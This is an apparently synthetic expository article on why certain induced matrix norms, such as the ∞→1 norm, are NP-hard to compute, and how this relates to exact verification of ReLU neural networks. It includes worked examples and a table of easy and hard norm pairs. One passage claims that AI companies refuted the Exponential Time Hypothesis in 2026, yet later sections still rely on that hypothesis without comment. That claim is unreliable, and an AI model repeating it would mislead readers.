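# NP-hard matrix norms and the hardness of exact neural network verification

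## What are induced norms, exact verification and NP-hardness?

The induced norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Its value depends on how one measures the lengths of the input and output vectors. For some ways of measuring length, a computer can find the norm quickly even for a very large matrix, but for others nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every matrix.

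Neural network verification poses a similar problem. An engineer takes an input that a network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a speed limit sign, and asks whether any small change to it could alter the classification. This also requires finding the worst case over a set of allowed vectors, and the general problem is also NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case efficiently. This raises the question of whether the two problems are hard for the same reason.

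### Norms of vectors and matrices

A norm assigns a length to a vector. Lewis (2010), in *A top nine list*, works with the three most common ones, which for a vector x = (x_1, …, x_n) are:

- l_1: ‖x‖_1 = |x_1| + … + |x_n|
- l_2: ‖x‖_2 = the square root of x_1² + … + x_n²
- l_infinity: ‖x‖_∞ = the largest of |x_1|, …, |x_n|

The vector (3, −2) therefore has length 5 in l_1, about 3.61 in l_2 and 3 in l_infinity. All three belong to the family of l_p norms. For any p ≥ 1, the l_p norm is the p-th root of |x_1|^p + … + |x_n|^p. As p grows, this approaches the largest |x_i|, which is why that norm is called l_infinity. The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors of length at most 1. In the plane it is a square for l_infinity, a disc for l_2 and a square rotated by 45 degrees for l_1.

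The dual of the l_p norm is the l_p* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. So l_1 and l_infinity are dual to each other, and l_2 is dual to itself. The dual norm of a vector w is the largest value that the linear function w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n reaches on the unit ball of l_p. For the earlier example w = (3, −2), each coordinate of x in the l_infinity ball can be anything between −1 and 1, so the maximum is at x = (1, −1), which gives 5, the l_1 norm of w. In the l_1 ball, the absolute values of the coordinates sum to at most 1, so the maximum is at x = (1, 0), which gives 3, the l_infinity norm of w.

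For a matrix A, the induced p→q norm is the largest value of ‖Ax‖_q over all x with ‖x‖_p ≤ 1. The input norm comes first, as in Lewis's notation, though papers differ on the order. For example, the ∞→1 norm uses the l_infinity norm on the input and the l_1 norm on the output.

Small cases are easy to do by hand. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, −2). Lewis proves that when the input norm is l_infinity, it is enough to try the sign vectors, whose entries are each 1 or −1. Since A has two columns, there are four of them.

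| x | Ax | ‖Ax‖_1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 5) | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, −5) | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | 4 |

The ∞→1 norm of A is 6. No other x gives a larger value, because the l_infinity ball is a cube whose corners are the sign vectors, and every point of a cube is a weighted average of its corners. By the triangle inequality, the l_1 length of Ax is at most the same weighted average of the lengths of the corners' images, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For instance, the point (0, 1) lies halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its image (2, −2) has l_1 length 4, which is below the average of 4 and 6, the lengths of those two corners' images.

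With n columns there are 2^n sign vectors. Since x and −x give the same length, only half of them need to be checked, but for 100 columns that still leaves about 6 × 10^29. A machine that checked a billion per second would need about 20 trillion years.

A problem with a long list of candidates can still be easy. Lewis's corner argument holds for every output norm, including l_infinity, but the ∞→∞ norm is simply the largest l_1 norm of any row, which is 5 for A, so one pass over the entries replaces the search. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the ∞→1 norm, and Lewis credits Rohn (2000) with a proof that computing it is NP-hard.

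### Networks and the verification question

A standard feedforward neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the result, z. In a ReLU network, the hidden neurons, those between input and output, apply max(0, z), so each is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z unchanged. For any fixed set of "on" neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore linear, up to a constant, on each of finitely many regions of its input space. A one-hidden-layer network has a single layer of such neurons, followed by a linear output.

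A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, and assigns an input to the class with the largest logit. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls a network robust at an input x0 if every input within distance ε of x0 gets the same class as x0. This can be checked against one rival class at a time using the logit difference, which is the rival's logit minus that of the correct class. Exact verification is the problem of deciding, given the network, the input x0, a radius ε, a norm and a threshold, whether some perturbation of norm at most ε pushes the logit difference above the threshold. For a change of class, the threshold is 0. The norm determines how the size of a perturbation is measured. With l_infinity, every pixel may change by up to ε, while with l_1, the changes to all the pixels may total at most ε.

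A program that always settles this question correctly, if given enough time, is a complete verifier. Many programs settle for less and compute a sound bound, a number that the true worst case never exceeds, though it may lie well above it. A toy network with one input shows the difference. Suppose the logit difference is

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

with x0 = 0 and ε = 1, so that x ranges from −1 to 1. For negative x the second neuron is off and f(x) = x + 1. For positive x both neurons are on and f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true worst case is 1, and a complete verifier could find it as above, by going through the on/off patterns one after another. A cheaper method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 2. This is a sound bound, and a loose one, because the first neuron reaches 2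 only at x = 1, where the second neuron's output is 1 rather than 0.

The easily computed bound proves the network safe if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 1.5, even though the network is safe in both cases. Trying out perturbations can prove a network unsafe by finding a successful attack, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it safe. Checking every pattern avoids both problems, but k hidden neurons have up to 2^k patterns, so the number of patterns can grow exponentially, as the number of sign vectors does.

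### Why linear classifiers are easy

Without the ReLU neurons the difficulty disappears. In a linear classifier the logit difference is w·x + b for some weight vector w and constant b. A perturbation δ changes it by exactly w·δ, wherever x0 happens to be. The largest possible change over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is, by the definition of the dual norm, ε‖w‖_{p*}. The worst case is therefore

w·x0 + b + ε‖w‖_{p*}

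and exact verification comes down to comparing this one number with the threshold.

If w = (3, −2) as before, ε = 0.1, and the correct class leads by 0.4 at x0, an l_infinity perturbation can raise the rival's relative score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is enough to change the class. An l_2 perturbation can raise it by at most about 0.36 and an l_1 perturbation by at most 0.3, so neither can change the class. Lewis's formulas for induced norms give the same three dual norms when applied to a matrix with a single row. The output of such a matrix is a single number, so the choice of output norm doesn't matter.

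Depth alone does not change this, since a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear function. Wurm proves that for purely linear networks, with distances in l_1 or l_infinity, robustness is decidable in polynomial time. The hardness of exact verification must therefore come from neurons switching between off and on.

### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input in bits. Wurm restricts the weights and biases to rational numbers so that this length is finite. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time given a short certificate.

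In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs in a given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a method for finding 300 mutual friends that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size.

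The norm problem fits this mould when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the ∞→1 norm of A at least 6?" Here the certificate is (1, −1), which anyone can check by multiplying out. Such questions are also enough to find the norm itself when the entries of the matrix are integers. The norm is then an integer no larger than the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so a few questions, each halving the remaining range, determine it.

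The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose *no*-answers have short certificates. "Is this network robust at x0?" is a natural candidate, since a successful perturbation shows that the answer is *no*. Wurm points out that using the perturbation itself as the certificate would require a guarantee that this vector of real numbers has a short description. Wurm's certificate is instead the on/off pattern of the neurons at the bad input. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining conditions are all linear inequalities: each "on" neuron has a nonnegative sum, each "off" neuron has a nonpositive one, the input lies in the ball and the output violates the requirement. Linear programming decides in polynomial time whether these inequalities have a solution. In the toy network with threshold 0.5, the pattern "both on" leaves the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1 > 0.5, which x = 0 satisfies.

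This puts robustness of ReLU networks in coNP for l_1 and l_infinity, because linear inequalities can describe their balls. The l_2 ball is round, so the proof does not directly apply to it. In some papers, the question is instead whether a successful perturbation exists, which puts the problem in NP. This is only a difference in phrasing, since a program that answers either question also answers the other.

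Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. One of Wurm's proofs contains a small example. To compare class j with all the other classes at once, Wurm adds neurons that compute the sum of max(0, N_i(x) − N_j(x)) over all classes i, where N_i(x) is the logit of class i. The sum is zero exactly where no other class has a larger logit than class j, and positive everywhere else. This turns a question about many classes into a question about whether one output stays at zero, so a fast method for the second question would also give a fast method for the first.

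A reduction from X to Y therefore shows that Y is at least as hard as X. To prove a new problem hard, one must reduce a known hard problem to it. Reducing the new problem to a hard one does not show that the new problem is hard. For example, one can write the task of finding the largest number in a list as an integer program, and integer programming is NP-hard, yet finding the largest number is trivial. Likewise, writing network verification as an integer program gives a way to attack the problem but no evidence that it is hard. Such evidence requires a construction that turns an arbitrary instance of a hard problem into a network whose worst case reveals the answer. For the ∞→1 norm, the usual starting point is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

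A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would then give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP, and P would equal NP. The hardness results for norms and networks therefore rule out fast algorithms only under the assumption that P ≠ NP, or a stronger one. Some finer results assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026 (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

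P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumours of unpublished AI results, but these had produced no public answer by 3 December. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the US National Security Agency said on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed cryptographic discoveries, but the agency named no algorithms.

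Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem need not be hard on every instance, because the definition concerns algorithms that must be fast on all instances. Computational Complexity notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while solvers still work well on the problems people care about. A complete verifier may therefore finish within seconds on one network and run for years on another of the same size.

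## Why is the l_infinity-to-l_1 norm NP-hard to compute?

The ∞→1 norm is NP-hard to compute because a fast method for computing it would also solve Max-Cut, an NP-hard graph problem. For any graph, it is easy to write down a matrix whose ∞→1 norm is exactly twice the size of the graph's largest cut.

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. In its yes-or-no form, Max-Cut is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least K. Foniok (2007), in *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete*, credits Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer with proving that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

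For example, the triangle graph has three nodes and an edge between each pair. Its maximum cut is 2. Putting node 3 in one group and nodes 1 and 2 in the other cuts two edges, and no split cuts all three because two of the nodes always share a group.

### From a graph to a matrix

Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, build a matrix B with one column per node and one row per edge. The row for the edge between nodes i and j has 1 in column i, −1 in column j and 0 everywhere else. It makes no difference which end gets the 1. For the triangle, the rows are:

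- edge 1–2: (1, −1, 0)
- edge 1–3: (1, 0, −1)
- edge 2–3: (0, 1, −1)

The vector Bx has the entry x_i − x_j for each edge, so ‖Bx‖_1 is the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges. This sum is a convex function of x, meaning its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds the same average of its values at those points. Its maximum over the l_infinity ball therefore occurs at a corner, as in the earlier 2×2 example.

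Each corner describes a cut, with the nodes where x_i = 1 in one group and the nodes where x_i = −1 in the other. An edge inside a group contributes |1 − 1| = 0 to the sum, and an edge between the groups contributes |1 − (−1)| = 2. So ‖Bx‖_1 is twice the size of the cut at every corner, and the ∞→1 norm of B is twice the maximum cut.

The cube for the triangle graph has eight corners. Four are listed here, and the other four are their negatives, which describe the same cuts and give the same lengths.

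| x | Group of one | Edges cut | Bx | ‖Bx‖_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | node 3 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) | 4 |
| (1, −1, 1) | node 2 | 2 | (2, 0, −2) | 4 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | node 1 | 2 | (−2, −2, 0) | 4 |

The norm is 4, reached for instance at (1, 1, −1). Points between the corners can match the best corner but cannot exceed it. For example, (1, 0, −1), which puts node 2 on neither side, gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. It lies halfway between (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1), which also give 4.

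A graph has a cut of size at least K exactly when the ∞→1 norm of B is at least 2K. Writing down B takes time proportional to the number of edges times the number of nodes, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the norm would give one for Max-Cut. The entries of B are all −1, 0 or 1, so the hardness doesn't depend on large or very precise numbers. It also doesn't depend on the matrix having more rows than columns because, as Hendrickx and Olshevsky note, adding columns of zeros makes B square without changing the norm.

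### The bilinear form and the graph Laplacian

Since l_1 is the dual of l_infinity, ‖Ax‖_1 is the largest value of y·Ax over all sign vectors y. This turns the norm into a problem about signs alone:

‖A‖_{∞→1} = the maximum of Σ a_ij y_i x_j over all choices of y_i and x_j in {−1, 1}

The sum includes every entry of the matrix, multiplied by the sign for its row and the sign for its column. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) calls maximizing this sum the Grothendieck problem. For the triangle, x = (1, 1, −1) and y = (1, 1, 1) give the maximum of 4. Rows and columns play the same role in the sum, so a matrix and its transpose have the same ∞→1 norm.

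With this form, one can show that the problem stays hard even when A is positive semidefinite, meaning that A is symmetric and xᵀAx is never negative. One such matrix is the graph Laplacian L = BᵀB, which has the number of edges at each node on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of nodes that an edge joins, and 0 elsewhere. The triangle's Laplacian has rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

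For any x, xᵀLx is the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the edges, so at a corner it is four times the size of the cut. Choosing y = x in the bilinear form therefore gives at least four times the maximum cut. Steinberg (2005), in *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization*, sets out why no other choice of y does better. Let z = (x + y)/2 and w = (x − y)/2. Multiplying out gives

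yᵀLx = zᵀLz − wᵀLw

Since L is positive semidefinite, the second term can only lower the total. The vector z lies in the cube and zᵀLz is convex in z, so zᵀLz is at most its largest value at a corner. The ∞→1 norm of L is therefore four times the maximum cut. For the triangle, L(1, 1, −1) = (2, 2, −4), which has l_1 norm 8, four times the triangle's maximum cut of 2.

Restricting the problem to positive semidefinite matrices doesn't make it easy, even though maximizing xᵀLx over an l_2 ball is. The maximum over the ball is the largest eigenvalue of L times the squared radius, and standard routines compute eigenvalues quickly. For the triangle, the largest eigenvalue is 3 and the smallest l_2 ball containing the cube has radius √3, so the maximum over the ball is 9. One point that attains it is about (1.22, 0, −1.22), which lies outside the cube. The maximum over the cube is 8, and the hard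 part is getting from 9 to 8, because that requires knowing which corner is best.

### Why the signs are hard to choose

The problem's difficulty depends on whether there is some way to rule out most of the sign vectors, not on their number alone, as the ∞→∞ norm shows. There usually is such a way when minimizing a convex function. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan point out that methods based on gradient descent find the minimum efficiently, since a point that no small step improves is already the best one. When maximizing a convex function, a corner can be better than everything near it and still be far from the best.

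In the bilinear form y^T A x, if the column signs x are fixed, the best choice of each row sign y_i is the sign of the i-th entry of Ax. The best x for a fixed y is just as easy to find. A natural method is to alternate between the two, but it can stop before reaching the maximum. Let A have rows (1, 3) and (3, −2), and start at x = (1, 1). Then Ax = (4, 1), so the best y is (1, 1) and the total is 5. For that y, the column totals are 4 and 1, so the best x is again (1, 1) and the method stops. But x = (1, −1) gives Ax = (−2, 5), with l_1 length 7. Reaching this larger value means changing x_2 and y_1 together, and changing either one alone lowers the total.

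Such conflicts arise only when the matrix has entries of both signs. Alon and Naor observe in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* that if no entry is negative, setting every sign to 1 is optimal, so the norm is the sum of the entries. Objois and Vladu (2025) note in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* that results for nonnegative matrices also apply to any matrix that becomes nonnegative after flipping the signs of some rows and columns. These flips do not change the norm.

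For the matrix B of a graph, this easy case occurs when some cut contains every edge. Each row contains a 1 and a −1, which get the same sign only if exactly one of their columns is flipped, so the flipped and unflipped columns must form such a cut. We can easily look for one by putting one node in the first group, its neighbours in the second, their neighbours in the first, and so on until every node is placed or two neighbours land in the same group. If the cut exists, the norm of B is twice the number of edges.

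This procedure fails on the triangle because nodes 2 and 3 both have to be opposite node 1, which puts them on the same side. The absolute values of the entries add up to 6, but the norm is only 4 because one edge has to stay uncut. Any of the three edges can be the uncut one, but in a large graph with many overlapping odd cycles, leaving one edge uncut affects which others can still be cut, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the best combination.

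### Rohn's theorem and what followed

According to Rohn (2007), in *Nonsingularity, positive definiteness, and positive invertibility under fixed-point data rounding*, hardly anyone had studied the ∞→1 norm before it found applications in interval analysis, the study of calculations with inexact data. It first attracted attention there through the question of whether a matrix known only approximately could be singular, meaning that it sends some nonzero vector to zero and so has no inverse. Suppose each entry of the true matrix is within δ of the corresponding entry of a known invertible matrix M. Rohn shows that the true matrix is certain to be invertible exactly when δ times the ∞→1 norm of M's inverse is less than 1.

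Poljak and Rohn proved in 1993 that checking for singular matrices in this way is NP-hard. Their reduction, which Foniok retells, also starts from Max-Cut, but it needs an invertible matrix. The Laplacian is not invertible because it sends (1, 1, …, 1) to zero. For a graph with n nodes and m edges, they instead use a matrix with 2m + 1 on the diagonal and −1 in the entries for each edge. The large diagonal makes y = x the best choice, and the maximum over signs becomes n(2m + 1) − 2m plus four times the maximum cut. For the triangle, whose maximum cut is 2, this gives 21 − 6 + 8 = 23.

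The inverse of this 3×3 matrix has 0.15 on the diagonal and 0.025 elsewhere. If the engineer's matrix M is this inverse, it stays invertible as long as every error is smaller than 1/23, or about 0.043. It becomes singular if we subtract exactly 1/23 from each entry whose row and column belong to nodes in the same group of a maximum cut, and add 1/23 to the rest. The signs of the errors in this worst perturbation therefore identify a maximum cut of the graph.

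Rohn (1995), in *NP-Hardness Results for Some Linear and Quadratic Problems*, showed that the maximum over signs equals the ∞→1 norm, and so proved that the norm is NP-hard to compute. Lewis credits the journal version, published in 2000. Rohn's matrices have n on the diagonal and −1 or 0 elsewhere, and they are positive definite (xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x). For the triangle, the matrix has norm 11. Since the norm of such a matrix is an integer, an estimate with an error below 1/2 would determine it exactly, so estimating the norm that closely is also NP-hard.

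Alon and Naor gave a different reduction, in which each edge contributes a row of B and the negative of that row. The norm is then four times the maximum cut. Every row and column of this matrix sums to zero, which let them prove the same hardness for the cut norm, the largest absolute total from choosing some rows and some columns and summing the entries where they meet. They also used Håstad's theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, so the same limit applies to the ∞→1 norm.

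In a master's thesis at the Technion, Steinberg proved that computing a matrix norm is NP-hard whenever its input exponent is larger than its output exponent. Hendrickx and Olshevsky then strengthened the result for an l_infinity input by showing that, for every rational output exponent p ≥ 1, even approximating the ∞→p norm to within some fixed relative error is NP-hard.

Their proof uses the same matrix B. At a corner, each cut edge adds 2^p to the p-th power of the length, so the ∞→p norm of B is 2c^(1/p), where c is the size of the maximum cut. For the triangle and p = 2, this is 2√2, or about 2.83. Halving an estimate of the norm and raising the result to the power p therefore gives an estimate of c.

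Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could estimate c with an error always slightly less than one part in 33, in either direction. Multiplying its estimate by about 33/34 would give a number that never exceeds c and is always more than 16/17 of c. Unless P = NP, Håstad's theorem rules this out, so for p = 1 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the norm to within just under 3%.

For larger p, raising the estimate to the p-th power magnifies its error, so the proof rules out only more precise estimates, those with a relative error below roughly 1/(33p·2^(p−1)). This threshold is about 0.76% for p = 2 and 0.25% for p = 3. As p grows, 2c^(1/p) approaches 2 for every graph with at least one edge, so in the limit the norm no longer depends on the cut. This agrees with the row formula for the ∞→∞ norm, since every row of B has l_1 norm 2.

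## Which pairs of norms are easy, and which are hard?

Matrix norms are quick to compute when the input norm is l_1, when the output norm is l_infinity, or when both are l_2. Nobody has found another easy family, and most other pairs are known to be NP-hard. The main gap in the hardness proofs is the range where the input exponent is below 2 and the output exponent is above 2.

### The three easy families

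The l_1 ball in n dimensions has only 2n corners, the vectors with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, whereas the cube has 2^n. A convex function again reaches its maximum at a corner, and multiplying A by the corner with a 1 in position j gives the j-th column of A. The 1→q norm is therefore the largest l_q norm of any column. The example matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, −2) has columns (1, 3) and (2, −2). Both have l_1 norm 4, so the 1→1 norm is 4.

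If the output norm is l_infinity, the matrix norm is easy to compute for any input norm l_p. ‖Ax‖_∞ is the largest |r·x| over the rows r of A, so we can maximize |r·x| for each row separately. Over the unit l_p ball, that maximum is the dual norm of r, written l_p*. The p→∞ norm is therefore the largest l_p* norm of any row. For p = ∞, this is the earlier row formula, which gives 5 for A.

This shortcut fails for an l_1 output because the norm sums the absolute values of the entries of Ax, and the same x must be used for every row. The first row of A reaches 3 at (1, 1) and the second reaches 5 at (1, −1). No x achieves both, and the ∞→1 norm is 6 rather than 8.

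The 2→2 norm is easy for a different reason. The squared length of Ax is xᵀAᵀAx, and since AᵀA is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors. If x has length 1 and coordinates t_1, …, t_n along these eigenvectors, then

‖Ax‖_2² = λ_1t_1² + … + λ_nt_n², where t_1² + … + t_n² = 1

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues λ_i, so its maximum is the largest eigenvalue. The norm is the square root of that eigenvalue, or equivalently the largest singular value of A. In the example, AᵀA has rows (10, −4) and (−4, 8) and eigenvalues 9 ± √17, so the 2→2 norm is √(9 + √17), or about 3.62. For the triangle's matrix B, BᵀB is the Laplacian, whose largest eigenvalue is 3, so the norm is √3.

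The argument depends on the l_2 ball being round, which means that rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors leaves every l_2 length unchanged. Rotation can change lengths in other norms. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its l_1 length from 1 to about 1.41.

### Duality

Every induced norm of A equals an induced norm of its transpose. The proof uses the fact that the l_q length of a vector is the largest value of its product with any y in the l_q* ball:

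- ‖A‖_{p→q} is the maximum of ‖Ax‖_q over ‖x‖_p ≤ 1.
- This is the maximum of y·Ax over ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 and ‖y‖_{q*} ≤ 1.
- Since y·Ax = (Aᵀy)·x, maximizing over x first gives the maximum of ‖Aᵀy‖_{p*} over ‖y‖_{q*} ≤ 1.

The last expression is ‖Aᵀ‖_{q*→p*}, so the p→q norm of A equals the q*→p* norm of Aᵀ. The row formula for p→∞ norms is therefore the column formula for 1→q norms applied to Aᵀ.

Duality also helps with the 2→1 norm, since the l_2 ball has no corners to try. The 2→1 norm of A is the ∞→2 norm of Aᵀ, which has rows (1, 3) and (2, −2). The corner (1, 1) gives (4, 0), of length 4, and (1, −1) gives (−2, 4), of length √20, so the norm is about 4.47. This completes the set of nine norms that Lewis compares, shown here for A:

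| Input norm | Output l_1 | Output l_2 | Output l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |
| l_2 | 4.47 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| l_infinity | 6 | 5.10 | 5 |

Six of the nine pairs belong to the easy families. The other three are 2→1, ∞→1 and ∞→2, and Lewis shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for computing any one of these norms would imply P = NP.

We can plot each pair as the point (1/p, 1/q) in a square. Duality reflects the square across the diagonal 1/p + 1/q = 1, so we only need to study one side of that line. Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023) take this approach in *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm*. The reflection preserves whether p is greater or less than q, and it swaps pairs whose exponents both exceed 2 with pairs whose exponents are both below 2.

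### Hardness when the input exponent is at least the output exponent

Steinberg conjectured in 2005 that every pair outside the three easy families is NP-hard. Steinberg proved this for exact computation whenever p > q, which includes pairs such as 3→2 and 5→4, where the input ball has no corners.

The hardness of the ∞→2 norm follows from the Max-Cut reduction in one more step. Any positive semidefinite matrix M factors as BᵀB for some matrix B, so xᵀMx = ‖Bx‖₂². As with the Laplacian, the ∞→1 norm of M is the largest value of xᵀMx over the cube, so it equals the square of the ∞→2 norm of B. For the triangle, these norms are 8 and 2√2. A fast method for the ∞→2 norm would therefore also compute the ∞→1 norm of positive semidefinite matrices, a problem already proved hard. By duality, the 2→1 norm is also hard.

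Hendrickx and Olshevsky proved that computing the p→p norm is NP-hard for every rational p other than 1 and 2. The l_p ball is rounded for 1 < p < ∞, which creates a new difficulty because the maximum need not occur at a sign vector. For p > 2, they solved this by adding a matrix C that makes sign vectors the best choice.

To build C, arrange the coordinates in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, C has one row that computes x_i + x_{i+1} and another that computes x_i − x_{i+1}. For any two numbers a and b,

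|a + b|^p + |a − b|^p ≤ 2^(p−1) × (|a|^p + |b|^p)

and for p > 2 the two sides are equal only if |a| = |b|. Adding these inequalities around the circle shows that ‖Cx‖_p is at most 2‖x‖_p. It reaches this limit only when all the coordinates of x have the same absolute value, which means that x is a multiple of a sign vector. At p = 2 the two sides are always equal, so C favours no direction and the construction fails, as it must if the 2→2 norm is easy.

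The next step is to stack a large multiple αC on top of the graph matrix B. The rows of αC force the best x to lie very close to a multiple of a sign vector. All sign vectors give the same value on those rows, so the rows of B determine which one is best, and it corresponds to a maximum cut.

For the triangle and p = 4, the rows of αC contribute 48α⁴ to the sum of fourth powers for every sign vector, and each cut edge adds 16. The formula in the proof sets α to 839,808, so cutting two edges instead of none raises the norm by only about three parts in 10^25, and an algorithm needs extreme precision to detect the difference.

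The theorem rules out only algorithms that can reach any relative error ε in time polynomial in both the size of the matrix and 1/ε. For fixed p, the precision the proof needs grows polynomially with the number of nodes, so such an algorithm would solve Max-Cut in polynomial time. A fast method with a fixed error of 1% would not contradict the theorem. However, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, working independently at about the same time, showed that approximating the norm within any constant factor is NP-hard when p ≥ q and the exponents are either both above 2 or both below 2.

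Duality covers the exponents that the construction with C leaves out. For every p between 1 and 2, the p→p norm of a matrix equals the q→q norm of its transpose, where q = p/(p − 1) is greater than 2. For example, the 4/3→4/3 norm of a matrix is the 4→4 norm of its transpose.

### Norms with a smaller input exponent

When p < q, theorists call the norm hypercontractive. The Max-Cut approach works less well here because these norms favor vectors that concentrate their weight on a few coordinates. For the identity matrix, the 2→4 norm is 1, and a vector with a single nonzero entry, scaled to l_2 length 1, reaches it. A sign vector of the same length gives only n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for n = 10,000.

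To read off a cut, a reduction needs a sign for every node, but a vector with only a few large entries gives no information about the other nodes. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, identify these sparse "cheating" solutions as the obstacle to the usual reductions for all hypercontractive norms.

*Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (Barak, Brandão and colleagues, 2012) gave the first hardness result for any pair with p < q. Its proof starts from tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices (a matrix has two). The injective norm of a tensor is the largest total obtainable by multiplying it by one l_2 unit vector per index. For a matrix this is the 2→2 norm, but computing it is already NP-hard for tensors with three indices.

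The fourth power of the 2→4 norm is the maximum of ‖Ax‖_4⁴ over unit vectors x. This is the injective norm of a tensor with four indices, because ‖Ax‖_4⁴ is the sum of (r·x)⁴ over the rows r of A, and each term multiplies four copies of x. Only some tensors arise this way, but Barak and colleagues reduce the problem for general tensors to these. They conclude that the 2→4 norm is NP-hard to compute, even allowing a small relative error that shrinks like an inverse power of the dimension.

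They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2→4 norm within any constant factor, under a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. The assumption is that solving formulas of length n takes more than about 2^√n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. It follows from the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time must grow exponentially with n.

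Bhattiprolu and colleagues found a way around sparse solutions when p and q are on the same side of 2. Their proof for 2 < p < q has two steps:

1. They prove that the p→2 norm is hard to approximate for p > 2. Here the output exponent is the smaller one, so the problem rewards vectors that spread their weight.
2. They multiply the hard matrix A by a tall random matrix G that preserves lengths in a particular sense: with suitable scaling, ‖Gy‖_q is close to ‖y‖_2 for every y at once. The p→q norm of GA is then close to the p→2 norm of A.

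The second step changes the output norm but leaves the lengths being compared nearly unchanged, so sparse vectors gain no new advantage. Duality then extends the result to 1 < p < q < 2. In both ranges, approximating the norm within any constant factor is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which means a fast algorithm for any such approximation would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP.

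The trick with G does not reach pairs such as 2→4. It would have to start from a 2→2 norm, which is easy.

### What remains unproved

The 2→4 result extends to two other pairs. The 4/3→2 norm is NP-hard by duality, and the 4/3→4 norm is hard by the argument that linked the ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms. That argument rests on an identity that Steinberg states for every p. If M is positive semidefinite, its p→p* norm is the largest value of xᵀMx over the l_p ball. For M = AAᵀ and p = 4/3, this value is the square of the 4/3→2 norm of Aᵀ, which by duality equals the square of the 2→4 norm of A. A fast algorithm for 4/3→4 norms would therefore solve the 2→4 problem too.

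| Pair | Status | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, any q | easy | largest l_q norm of a column |
| any p, q = ∞ | easy | largest l_p* norm of a row |
| p = q = 2 | easy | largest singular value, to any desired precision |
| p > q | NP-hard | exact computation |
| p = q, rational, not 1 or 2 | NP-hard | approximation within any constant factor |
| 2 < p < q < ∞ or 1 < p < q < 2 | NP-hard under randomized reductions | approximation within any constant factor |
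| 2→4, 4/3→2 and 4/3→4 | NP-hard | approximation with an error that shrinks as the dimension grows |
| most other pairs with p < q and 1 < p ≤ 2 ≤ q < ∞ | open | Steinberg conjectures that they are NP-hard |

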